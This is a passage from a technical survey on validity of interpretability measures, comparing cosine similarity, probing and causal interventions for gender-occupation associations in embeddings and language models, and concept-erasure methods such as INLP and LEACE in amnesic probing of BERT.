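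The correlation of 0.55 between cosine and decoding is also somewhat suspect. Campbell and Fiske's logic requires methods that could fail independently, but probe scores and cosines are arithmetically linked, so some agreement is guaranteed. The causal effect has no such link to either, so its lower correlations with them are better, though limited, evidence of convergence.

### One association gives no correlation

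The researcher could compute the matrix only because she measured 84 occupations. A validity coefficient is the correlation between two measures of one construct, so it requires many units on which both measures vary. For "nurse" alone, in one model, she might get a cosine of 0.12, an accuracy of 70% and a rise of 0.3 in the log-odds, but she can't compute a correlation from one value of each measure. She can still compare each value with its own baseline and count how many exceed it, which is all we did with the toy models.

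In psychology the units are usually people. Cronbach and Meehl describe the familiar design, in which the investigator takes the test score and the criterion from the same subjects. An interpretability researcher can use pairs of concepts, layers, training runs with different random seeds, or models, and the meaning of the coefficient depends on which she chooses. It shows whether two measures rank occupations similarly if the units are occupations, and whether they find the association in the same part of the network if the units are layers. Thirty-two layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations, because each layer's activation is the previous layer's plus a few terms.

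Correlation coefficients computed over different units can have opposite signs. For example, the cosine and the causal effect could correlate positively across occupations within every model but negatively across models. This could happen if larger models had smaller cosines overall but responded more strongly to steering. Cosines between random directions shrink as the number of dimensions grows, and cosines between real concept directions may behave similarly.

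Models are also few and related to one another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies that treat existing training runs as observations. Developers have fully documented only a few runs, and newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, which makes it hard to attribute a difference to either. Desai and colleagues, who used 53 models from 31 families, resampled whole families to compute confidence intervals because models from one family tend to have similar scores. For interpretability, training one small model with many random seeds gives cleaner observations, since the runs differ only in their seed, but the results may not carry over to large models.

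Even a high correlation between two measures is weak evidence that they agree about a particular pair of concepts. If they correlate at 0.7 across occupations, one accounts for 49% of the variance in the other, so they could easily disagree about "nurse". Correlation also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the effects. Causal effects between 0.001 and 0.002 could correlate perfectly with the cosine similarities and still be too small to make a practical difference to the model's choice of pronoun.

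### Noise lowers the ceiling

A low correlation between two measures may mean that they capture different things, or only that they are noisy. A language model with fixed weights computes the same activations for the same input, so most of the noise comes from the researcher's choice of sentences, prompt wording, and random seed for training the probe.

Write each measure as a repeatable part plus an error, X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that is repeatable, var(T_X)/var(X). If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the repeatable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do add to the variances by which we divide to get the correlation. Hence

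observed correlation = correlation of the repeatable parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Measurement error lowers the correlation between two measures, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, they would correlate at about √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55, apart from sampling error, even if their repeatable parts were identical. A correlation of 0.5, though far below 1, would therefore not show that the measures disagree.

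These are the reliabilities of the two causal measures in the matrix. Dividing their observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.55 gives an estimated correlation of 0.73 between their repeatable parts. The decoding and causal measures of gender also correlate at 0.40, but they are more reliable, so the same correction gives only 0.58. The correction therefore makes the causal measures look worse at distinguishing gender from age. It may be too large, though. If the researcher used the same sentences for both causal measures, their errors are probably correlated, and part of the 0.40 is shared error that the correction inflates along with any real correlation.

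High reliability does not establish validity, because shared-method variance is perfectly repeatable. An example comes from research on circuits, which are the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuit-finding methods by how consistent their results are across repetitions, and notes that a method could score well on consistency by always choosing the same circuit, whatever the task. It therefore checks separately that the circuits from its own method reproduce the model's behavior. They do, although not consistently better than the circuits from the less stable method used for comparison.

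### Must the construct exist?

The matrix provides only one kind of validity evidence, which concerns how scores relate to other variables. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that all validity evidence belongs to a single argument about what a score means. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists the five kinds that psychologists now distinguish. For a gender probe, they would address whether the test sentences cover the range of occupations (content), whether the probe responds to gender and not to some correlate (response processes), whether different sentence templates give consistent scores (internal structure), whether the scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts (relations to other variables), and what follows from acting on the scores (consequences).

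Messick treats validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. A probe accuracy of 90% may be good evidence that gender is linearly decodable at layer 8 for a certain set of sentences, but poor evidence that the model associates nurses with women. Keeping these interpretations separate is useful, but Freiesleben objects that Messick's view offers little help in deciding what the construct is.

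Borsboom and colleagues (2004) rejected the whole approach as too permissive. In Lin's summary, they hold that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. Correlations with other measures are then at best a sign of validity. Freiesleben reports that they also objected to nomological networks because a position in a web of relations gives a term meaning without picking out any real thing, and because few psychological terms have a web specific enough to identify them.

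This is a serious objection to the idea that our three measures reflect a single "association". In the two-dimensional example, a change of coordinates raised the cosine from 0 to 0.8 while every output stayed the same. If an association is something the model does with its concepts, the cosine changed without any change in the attribute, which violates the second condition. If an association is closeness in activation space, the cosine measures it by definition, and the causal effect measures something else. Any combination of high and low results was possible in those models, so no single attribute can have caused all three results.

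Freiesleben defends the networks for capabilities such as reasoning. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways, and that interpretability research has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He says it would be too strict to refuse to speak of capabilities until someone finds the attribute, because such talk helps predict what models do. A realist who instead identifies a capability with behavior must also give up the causal claim, since a model's behavior on one task does not cause its behavior on another. He attributes the thinness of psychological networks to how hard it is to test the same people repeatedly, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy.

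The last reply is strong and applies to associations as well, since a researcher can measure thousands of concept pairs in an afternoon. The first reply is much weaker here. A link between "nurse" and "female" is closer to a specific concept like the Golden Gate Bridge than to a broad ability like reasoning, and a researcher can alter activations and weights directly, so she can test Borsboom's causal condition, which is rarely possible with people. Whether such a test could serve as a standard for the other measures is a separate question. It therefore seems reasonable to ask anyone who reports an association to say which property she means and to specify it through the network of predictions.

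### Validity in AI benchmarks

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the distinction between constructs and operationalizations to research on algorithmic fairness. They also co-wrote the study by Desai and colleagues, the largest application of Campbell and Fiske's ideas to AI covered here so far. It uses 56 benchmarks, each a set of test items with a scoring rule. Desai and colleagues labeled each benchmark with the concept it is said to measure, ranked the models on each, and correlated the rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores barely separated the models or depended heavily on output formatting.

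Safety benchmarks failed mainly on convergence. Rankings on benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with rankings on other benchmarks under the same label. Capability benchmarks failed on discrimination, since rankings on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two categories as within each. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations may mean that a safety concept has several dimensions, and that a general level of ability, which they did not subtract, could produce strong correlations among capability benchmarks.

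They also found method effects in a comparison that closely resembles our invented matrix. Two benchmarks for gender bias ranked models less similarly than a single benchmark did for gender and for race, the reverse of what one would hope. In another test, on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by another language model and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

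BBQ, a common test of social bias, is the most instructive example. Its items ask questions that can't be answered from the situation described, such as whether the man or the woman at a gym is strong, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This comparison doesn't require knowing the models' true bias, which is the main advantage of testing discriminant validity.

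### Validity in circuit research

In interpretability, the fullest adaptation of these ideas is Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out criteria for claims about circuits. Its measurements have no named author or published paper behind them, so they deserve less weight than its definitions. Its *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires at least two methods with different assumptions to show convergence, so two variants of ablation do not count. It measures agreement by the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both methods' circuits divided by the number in either, and suggests a pass mark of 0.5 for small circuits.

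The site's own example shows no convergent validity. For subject-verb agreement, a circuit derived from the model's weights and one derived from attribution patching (a fast estimate of the effect of swapping each activation) had an overlap of about 0. The site gives three possible explanations: one method is flawed, the two detect different real properties, or "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" is too vague to name one thing. The same three could explain any disagreement between a cosine and a causal effect.

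Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* gives an estimated overlap of about 0.67 between activation patching and a weights-only classifier for another well-known circuit, which identifies who receives something in a sentence. Some of that agreement may result from the classifier's training, because researchers train it on circuits that activation-based methods have already found (Mechanistic Validity, *B09 — Weight Classifier*).

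Published work gives firmer evidence that circuits depend on the method used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on several models and tasks. Even in the two models where the methods' scores agreed best, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.61, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close to isolating shared-method variance. The connections found by two gradient-based methods overlapped about ten times as much with each other as either set did with those found by ACDC, which removes connections step by step. The overlaps with ACDC were still 6.6 to 24.5 times a strict chance level, so the shared use of gradients does not explain all the agreement between methods. The comparison used only ten pairs of inputs.

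The methods may not be to blame for all of this disagreement. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used several discovery methods and, with each, found several good circuits for the same task, with small and variable overlap. If a network has many adequate circuits for a task, two sound methods can return different ones, and the mistake is to assume that there is only one to find. This assumption is a version of Borsboom's first condition that researchers can test.

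Discrimination gets less attention than convergence and is easy to test too leniently. The formula on the site's page about construct validity requires two methods to agree more about one circuit than about two different circuits. The sentence below the formula describes a stricter test: agreement between methods must exceed the similarity of different circuits found by one method. In our invented matrix, all the age measures pass the first test, but none fully passes the second. For linear probes, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* lays out a matrix with DAS, an analysis of weights, and probes for two concepts. It leaves every correlation blank because a standard probing study applies one method to one concept at a time.

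## Gender and occupation in word embeddings and language models

Researchers began comparing measures of the link between gender and occupation in word embeddings, before today's language models existed. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence around it. A training algorithm computes the vectors from the words that tend to occur near each other in a large collection of text, so words with similar neighbors get similar vectors. Researchers can compute cosines between these vectors and train classifiers on them. But an embedding has no output, so to measure a causal effect they have to build another system that takes the vectors as input.

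### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; later version in *Science*, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which became the most common cosine measure for embeddings. WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than with the pairings reversed, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure the association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

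WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as two groups of occupations, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as female and male terms. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

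Suppose X contains "nurse" and "librarian", Y contains "carpenter" and "mechanic", A contains "she" and "woman", and B contains "he" and "man". With invented cosines, the calculation might look like this:

| | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| librarian | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| carpenter | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
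| mechanic | 0.08 | 0.28 | −0.20 |

The averages of s are 0.15 for X and −0.15 for Y, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so d = 0.30/0.158 = 1.90, out of a maximum of 2. To test significance, the researcher splits the four words into two pairs in all six possible ways and counts the splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Only the real split does, so p = 1/6, which is not significant. With eight words in each list, as in WEAT's gender tests, there are 12,870 splits, so p can be as small as 1/12,870.

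Dividing by the standard deviation discards the absolute size of the associations. If a method weakened every association by 90%, all four values of s would be a tenth as large, but d would still be 1.90.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a 300-dimensional embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. Female terms were closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). Across 50 occupations, a related cosine score correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation, as reported in US labor statistics. These results are good evidence that the cosine reflects who does which job, or at least how people write about it, but they don't show that a system using the vectors would treat anyone differently.

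### Debiased embeddings

If the vector for "nurse" is too close to "she", an obvious remedy is to move it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in 2016. They computed a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and removed the component along that direction from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. They also made these words equally close to both members of each gendered pair. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a version of GloVe that concentrates gender information in the last coordinate, which a user can drop.

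Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information the two methods left. They labeled each word "female" or "male" by projecting its vector from before debiasing onto the difference between "he" and "she". They took the 5,000 words with the most extreme projections, excluding words such as "mother", then trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. They also ran k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using labels, on the 1,000 most extreme words and checked whether its two groups matched the labels.

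| | Biased embedding | Debiased embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, method of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, method of Zhao and colleagues | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Clusters, method of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters, method of Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. The high accuracies for the biased embeddings are unsurprising, because the labels were computed from the same vectors. The accuracies after debiasing are much more informative, because debiasing removed the coordinate that defined the labels and the classifier had never seen the test words. These accuracies are probably higher than they would be for typical words, which have less extreme projections. The classifier was also nonlinear, so a linear probe might do worse.

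The vectors still predict gender after their gender component is removed, as in Model I of the two-dimensional example. In the debiased embeddings, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbors had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias was 0.747 before applying the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and 0.606 after.

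Whether cosine similarity shows an association in the debiased embeddings depends on which words represent gender. With pronouns it shows none, although the classifier finds a strong one. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, which use cosine similarity, with first names such as "Amy" and "Paul" as the gendered words. All three were still significant for both embeddings, although one only barely (p = 0.047). Debiasing removed the link between occupations and pronouns but left the links between occupations and other words with gendered connotations, which are enough for the classifier to find an association.

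Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening résumés could use the remaining information to learn to favor men. This is plausible given how accurate their classifier was, but they did not build such a program.

### Bias in applications

Researchers usually distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) defines intrinsic bias as bias within a model's representations and extrinsic bias as bias that appears when the model performs a task. Much work on debiasing assumed that reducing intrinsic bias would reduce extrinsic bias.

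Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption with WEAT. To get many embeddings with different amounts of bias, they used two methods that can each raise or lower it. The first deletes sentences from the training text. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. The second, Attract-Repel, changes vectors after training by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart. It can lower the bias by moving "she" toward "analyst" and away from "housekeeper".

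After each alteration, they computed WEAT, trained a new system on the altered vectors and measured the system's bias. This is a looser causal test than steering or ablation, because the new system can learn to use whatever gender information is left in the vectors, whereas the later layers of a language model stay fixed during an intervention.

The systems performed two kinds of task: coreference resolution (deciding which earlier word a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. Bias in coreference resolution is the difference in performance between sentences from the WinoBias dataset that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Bias in hate speech detection is the difference between tweets about different groups, such as men and women, in precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) or recall (the share of hateful tweets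 that the system flags).

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and embeddings:

- In coreference resolution, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its fragments.
- In English hate speech detection there was no overall correlation. For recall, a moderate positive correlation among embeddings altered after training and a moderate negative one among those altered through their text canceled out.
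- In Spanish hate speech detection, gender bias had no positive correlation with WEAT under any condition. Bias against migrants had one under a single narrow condition, which they thought was probably noise.

The direction of gender bias in English hate speech detectors depended on the embedding. Before the embeddings were altered, detectors using fastText were 10 points more precise on tweets about men than on tweets about women, while those using word2vec were 4 points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should test applications directly rather than use WEAT to judge debiasing.

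### Matching the words

WEAT's standard gender lists contrast career with family, mathematics with art, and science with art, whereas WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the correlations between the two kinds of metric were low because they measured different biases. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting and took WEAT's word lists from each task's data. For WinoBias, these were its stereotypically male and female jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her".

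They also computed a score called RNSB by training a logistic regression classifier to separate the two attribute lists and applying it to the target words. With the WinoBias lists, this is cross-decoding, because a gender classifier scores occupations. The table gives rank correlations with the gender bias of the finished system, measured with F1, which combines precision and recall. The last column uses WEAT's original career and family lists.

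| | WEAT, matched words | Classifier score, matched words | WEAT, original words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference without grammatical cues, word2vec | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Coreference without grammatical cues, fastText | 0.91 | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| Coreference with grammatical cues, word2vec | 0.91 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Coreference with grammatical cues, fastText | 0.89 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| Hate speech, word2vec | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
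| Hate speech, fastText | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

For coreference, matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to very strong. The classifier score performed worse than the cosine, perhaps because the WinoBias lists contain only four gendered words for training the classifier.

The comparison is flawed, however, because Katô and Miyao matched both the words they used to compute WEAT and the words they used to alter the embeddings. In the matched condition, they moved the vectors of occupations toward or away from pronouns, which directly affects both WEAT and WinoBias. In the unmatched condition, they moved words about careers, family, mathematics, science and art. This may have changed the bias on WinoBias very little, in which case the WinoBias scores would vary mostly by chance and could not correlate strongly with WEAT. Computing both versions of WEAT on the same altered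 embeddings would show how much of the improvement comes from measuring the right words.

F1 can hide bias in a hate speech detector, because a biased detector can gain recall while it loses precision. Katô and Miyao therefore predicted the sign of each correlation between WEAT and the gaps in precision or recall. If male words are close to hateful words, for instance, the detector should flag too many tweets about men, which should lower its precision on those tweets and raise its recall. Similar reasoning applies to racial bias, which they also tested. With matched words, all eight correlations have the expected sign, but their sizes range only from 0.09 to 0.33, and only the largest is significant at the 5% level. The eight results are also not independent, because precision and recall come from the same detectors. There may be a weak link, but it would be of little use for prediction.

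Katô and Miyao could not explain the difference between the tasks, but they hypothesized that the WinoBias score depends on which occupation the system connects to which pronoun, much as WEAT does, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. If they are right, the cosine predicts bias mainly in tasks that closely resemble the cosine test.

### Causal mediation inside GPT-2

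Language models predict pronouns, so researchers can test the association without training a second system. Vig and colleagues did this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the paths from a cause to its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In the language model, the cause is replacing "nurse" with "man", the outcome is the predicted pronoun, and the intermediate step, like the aspirin, is a neuron or attention head.

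If y is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", the total effect of the change is

total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

For "The nurse said that", this is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" in the text but holds the component at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, she keeps "nurse" in the text and sets the component to its value for "man".

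Vig and colleagues combined 169 professions with 17 sentence templates. The average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. With random weights, the average was 0.12, so the association comes from training. The logarithm of each profession's total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how male or female the profession is.

This correlation describes the model's output more than its internal workings. Adding 1 to the total effect and taking the logarithm gives log y("man") − log y("nurse"). Within one template, the first term is the same for every stereotypically female profession, so differences between those professions reflect only the pronouns the model ordinarily predicts after them.

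The indirect effects, which concern the inside of the model, were concentrated in a few places. To study attention, Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either of two people. Intervening on 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. Among neurons at the profession word's position, those in the word embeddings and the first layer had the largest effects.

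Strong effects in the embeddings are partly built into the design, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man" and must produce the total effect. The choice of "man" also limits what the swaps can show about stereotypes, because "man" is male by definition and is not an occupation. A neuron with a large indirect effect carries some difference between "nurse" and "man" that affects pronouns, but that difference may not be a stereotype about nurses. Swapping one occupation for another, as Trinley and colleagues did with DAS, tests the association more directly.

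### Internal and behavioral measures in current models

Studies of newer language models also have mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias when developers fine-tune a model for a task, but stronger ones when they only prompt it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to mismatched metrics, much as Katô and Miyao do. One earlier study, for instance, measured intrinsic bias by the probabilities a model assigned to stereotyped sentences and extrinsic bias by a classifier's ratings of text written for a different dataset. Sentence probabilities are outputs, so a correlation with them provides little evidence about activations.

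In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) computed a gender direction in four open models from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and projected the activations of 470 first names onto it. They trained logistic regression to predict each name's usual gender, either from the whole activation or from the projection alone. In Llama-3.1-8B the two were almost equally accurate, at 75.5% and 75.2%. The projection was more accurate than the whole activation in OLMo-7B (80.6% against 76.6%) and Phi-3.5-mini (70.6% against 65.7%), possibly because a classifier with thousands of weights overfits a few hundred names. It was clearly less accurate only in Mistral-7B, at 67.8% against 74.0%. Projections onto a random direction gave accuracies of 47% to 56%.

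The geometric and decoding measures largely agree about names. Mentioning an occupation near a name also shifted the name's projection. For example, "nurse" made it more feminine. When the models had to predict a person's occupation from a biography, more feminine names often raised the probability of female-dominated jobs. But the correlation between projections and predictions was limited, and An and colleagues consider the projection unreliable for detecting bias.

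*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) found a much closer relation in Qwen-1.8B, where projections of the inputs onto a gender vector correlated at 0.82 with the bias of the model's outputs. Steering with the vector also moved biased outputs toward the opposite gender. Yet most projections were positive, which would indicate a stronger female signal than the outputs contained. The projections ranked the inputs well, but their zero point was wrong. A validity coefficient can't detect this kind of error, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

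Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied the association between a user's demographic group and the model's representation of the user's expertise. Their internal measure was the projection of the activation onto the difference between the mean activations for statements by experts and for statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Their behavioral measure was the reading level of the model's answers to professional questions, assuming that a model gives more complex answers to people it represents as experts.

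They report that gender, race and socioeconomic status all affect the internal measure, while the reading level reflects mainly socioeconomic status. This would be a clear case of bias inside a model that a behavioral test misses. However, their evidence doesn't fully support the claim for gender and race. In the caption of their main figure, they state that they observed no significant differences, although they report significant ones within particular occupations. Some of the differences also contradict common stereotypes. For example, low-income, Hispanic and Black users had high expertise scores in Gemma-2-9B.

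Steering with the expertise direction changed how often the models recommended hiring a job candidate. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when Fuentes and Mueller added the direction and fell to 24.8% when they subtracted it. In Llama-3-8B, adding it raised the rate from 95.3% to 98.9%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 41.2%. Whether gender affects hiring recommendations through this direction depends on how far a change of gender moves the activation along it, which may be a small fraction of the steering vector. Steering by the shift that "woman" produces relative to "man" would show whether it does.

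A direction can also have a large causal effect without explaining a model's ordinary decisions. Steering more than halved Llama-3-8B's hiring rate, but Fuentes and Mueller found that without steering, the model's decisions depended on attributes other than the expertise score. The Gemma models' decisions did reflect the score.

### What remains when the measures target the same bias

Cosine similarity shows a strong association between gender and occupation in unaltered embeddings. After debiasing, it shows no association when gender is measured with pronouns, but still shows one with names. Decoding shows the association both before and after debiasing. The association has a causal effect in coreference tasks but almost none in hate speech tasks. It also has a causal effect inside GPT-2, although the swaps in that test used "man" rather than another occupation.

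Much of the conflict came from treating all of these as measurements of one "gender bias". The link between "nurse" and "she", the link between "nurse" and "receptionist", and a tendency to misjudge tweets about women are three different constructs. When Katô and Miyao used the same occupations and pronouns throughout, the cosine, the classifier score and the coreference system's behavior largely agreed on which embeddings were more biased.

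WEAT and WinoBias scores were highly correlated, but at a WEAT score of zero, which indicates no bias, the coreference systems still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. For anyone who wants to remove a bias, this gap matters more than the ranking. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT.

The debiased embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg examined still lack a causal test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected that removing a gender direction would lower WEAT without changing bias in applications, because each word keeps its old neighbors, and they used other methods in their experiments. Training the same coreference system once with the original vectors and once with the debiased ones would test that prediction and show whether the gender information the classifier recovered affects a system that uses the vectors.

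## Grammatical information that can be decoded but is little used

Experiments on grammar test directly whether a language model uses the information that a classifier can recover from it. They examine the association between a grammatical property of a word, such as its part of speech, and the model's prediction, rather than between two concepts in the input. Researchers delete the property from the activation and check whether the predictions get worse. Deleting a property is hard. In Gonen and Goldberg's debiased embeddings, a classifier could still recover gender after the gender direction was removed.

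### Erasing a property

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion until nothing is left for a linear probe to find:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the property.
2. Remove the component of every activation along w, as in ordinary ablation.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too.
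4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

A probe for a property with k labels has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the word embeddings of gendered words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so INLP protects only against linear probes.

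*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. The main reason is that a linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class mean, so if the means coincide, the average scores do too. (The theorem concerns the convex losses used to train probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the means are equal.)

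For a property with two values, it is therefore enough to remove the difference-of-means direction, a method called mean projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also equalizes the means but makes the smallest average change that can do so:

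h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the mean activation and W whitens the activations, giving them equal variance in all directions. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

In Model III of the two-dimensional example, different erasure methods give very different results. The activation is (a + 0.8b, 0.6b), where a and b are independent, and we want to erase a. INLP first removes the direction of the maximum-margin probe, (0.6, −0.8). This leaves a single number, 0.8a + b, which is 1.8 or −0.2 when a = +1 and 0.2 or −1.8 when a = −1. A threshold at 1 still classifies three of these four values correctly, so a second round removes this direction too, which erases b along with a. Mean projection leaves (0, 0.6b), and LEACE leaves (0.8b, 0.6b), which is exactly b·u_B.

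### Amnesic probing in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT, a 2018 Google model, needs to predict words from the context on both sides. They erased one property at a time from BERT's last layer and passed the result to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

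The table shows percentages for the setting in which BERT sees the word it has to predict. Its accuracy is about 94% when nothing is removed. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as "subject".

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
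| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded from the model but is little used. Probes detect them with accuracy well above the baseline, but erasing them slightly raises BERT's accuracy when it can see the word it is predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered accuracy by less than half as much in each case. BERT therefore makes some use of phrase boundaries in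 its last layer, but not much.

Part of speech matters far more, especially for short grammatical words. When the word was hidden, erasing the 12-label version of part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy in predicting conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal is 0.09 (p = 0.87), which they print as 8.5, evidently a percentage. But this correlation is fragile. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because one label covers 86% of words. If we subtract the share of the most common label from each probe accuracy, the rank correlation with the damage to word accuracy becomes 0.77. With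 only six properties, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation because they can be decoded but are barely used, and one such property is enough to show that decodability does not imply use.

The damage figures are also questionable, because erasing dependency labels removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30. Even the random control reduces accuracy to 12.3%.

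In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with different erasers. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure and, in parentheses, after a random removal of the same size.

| Eraser | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
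| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
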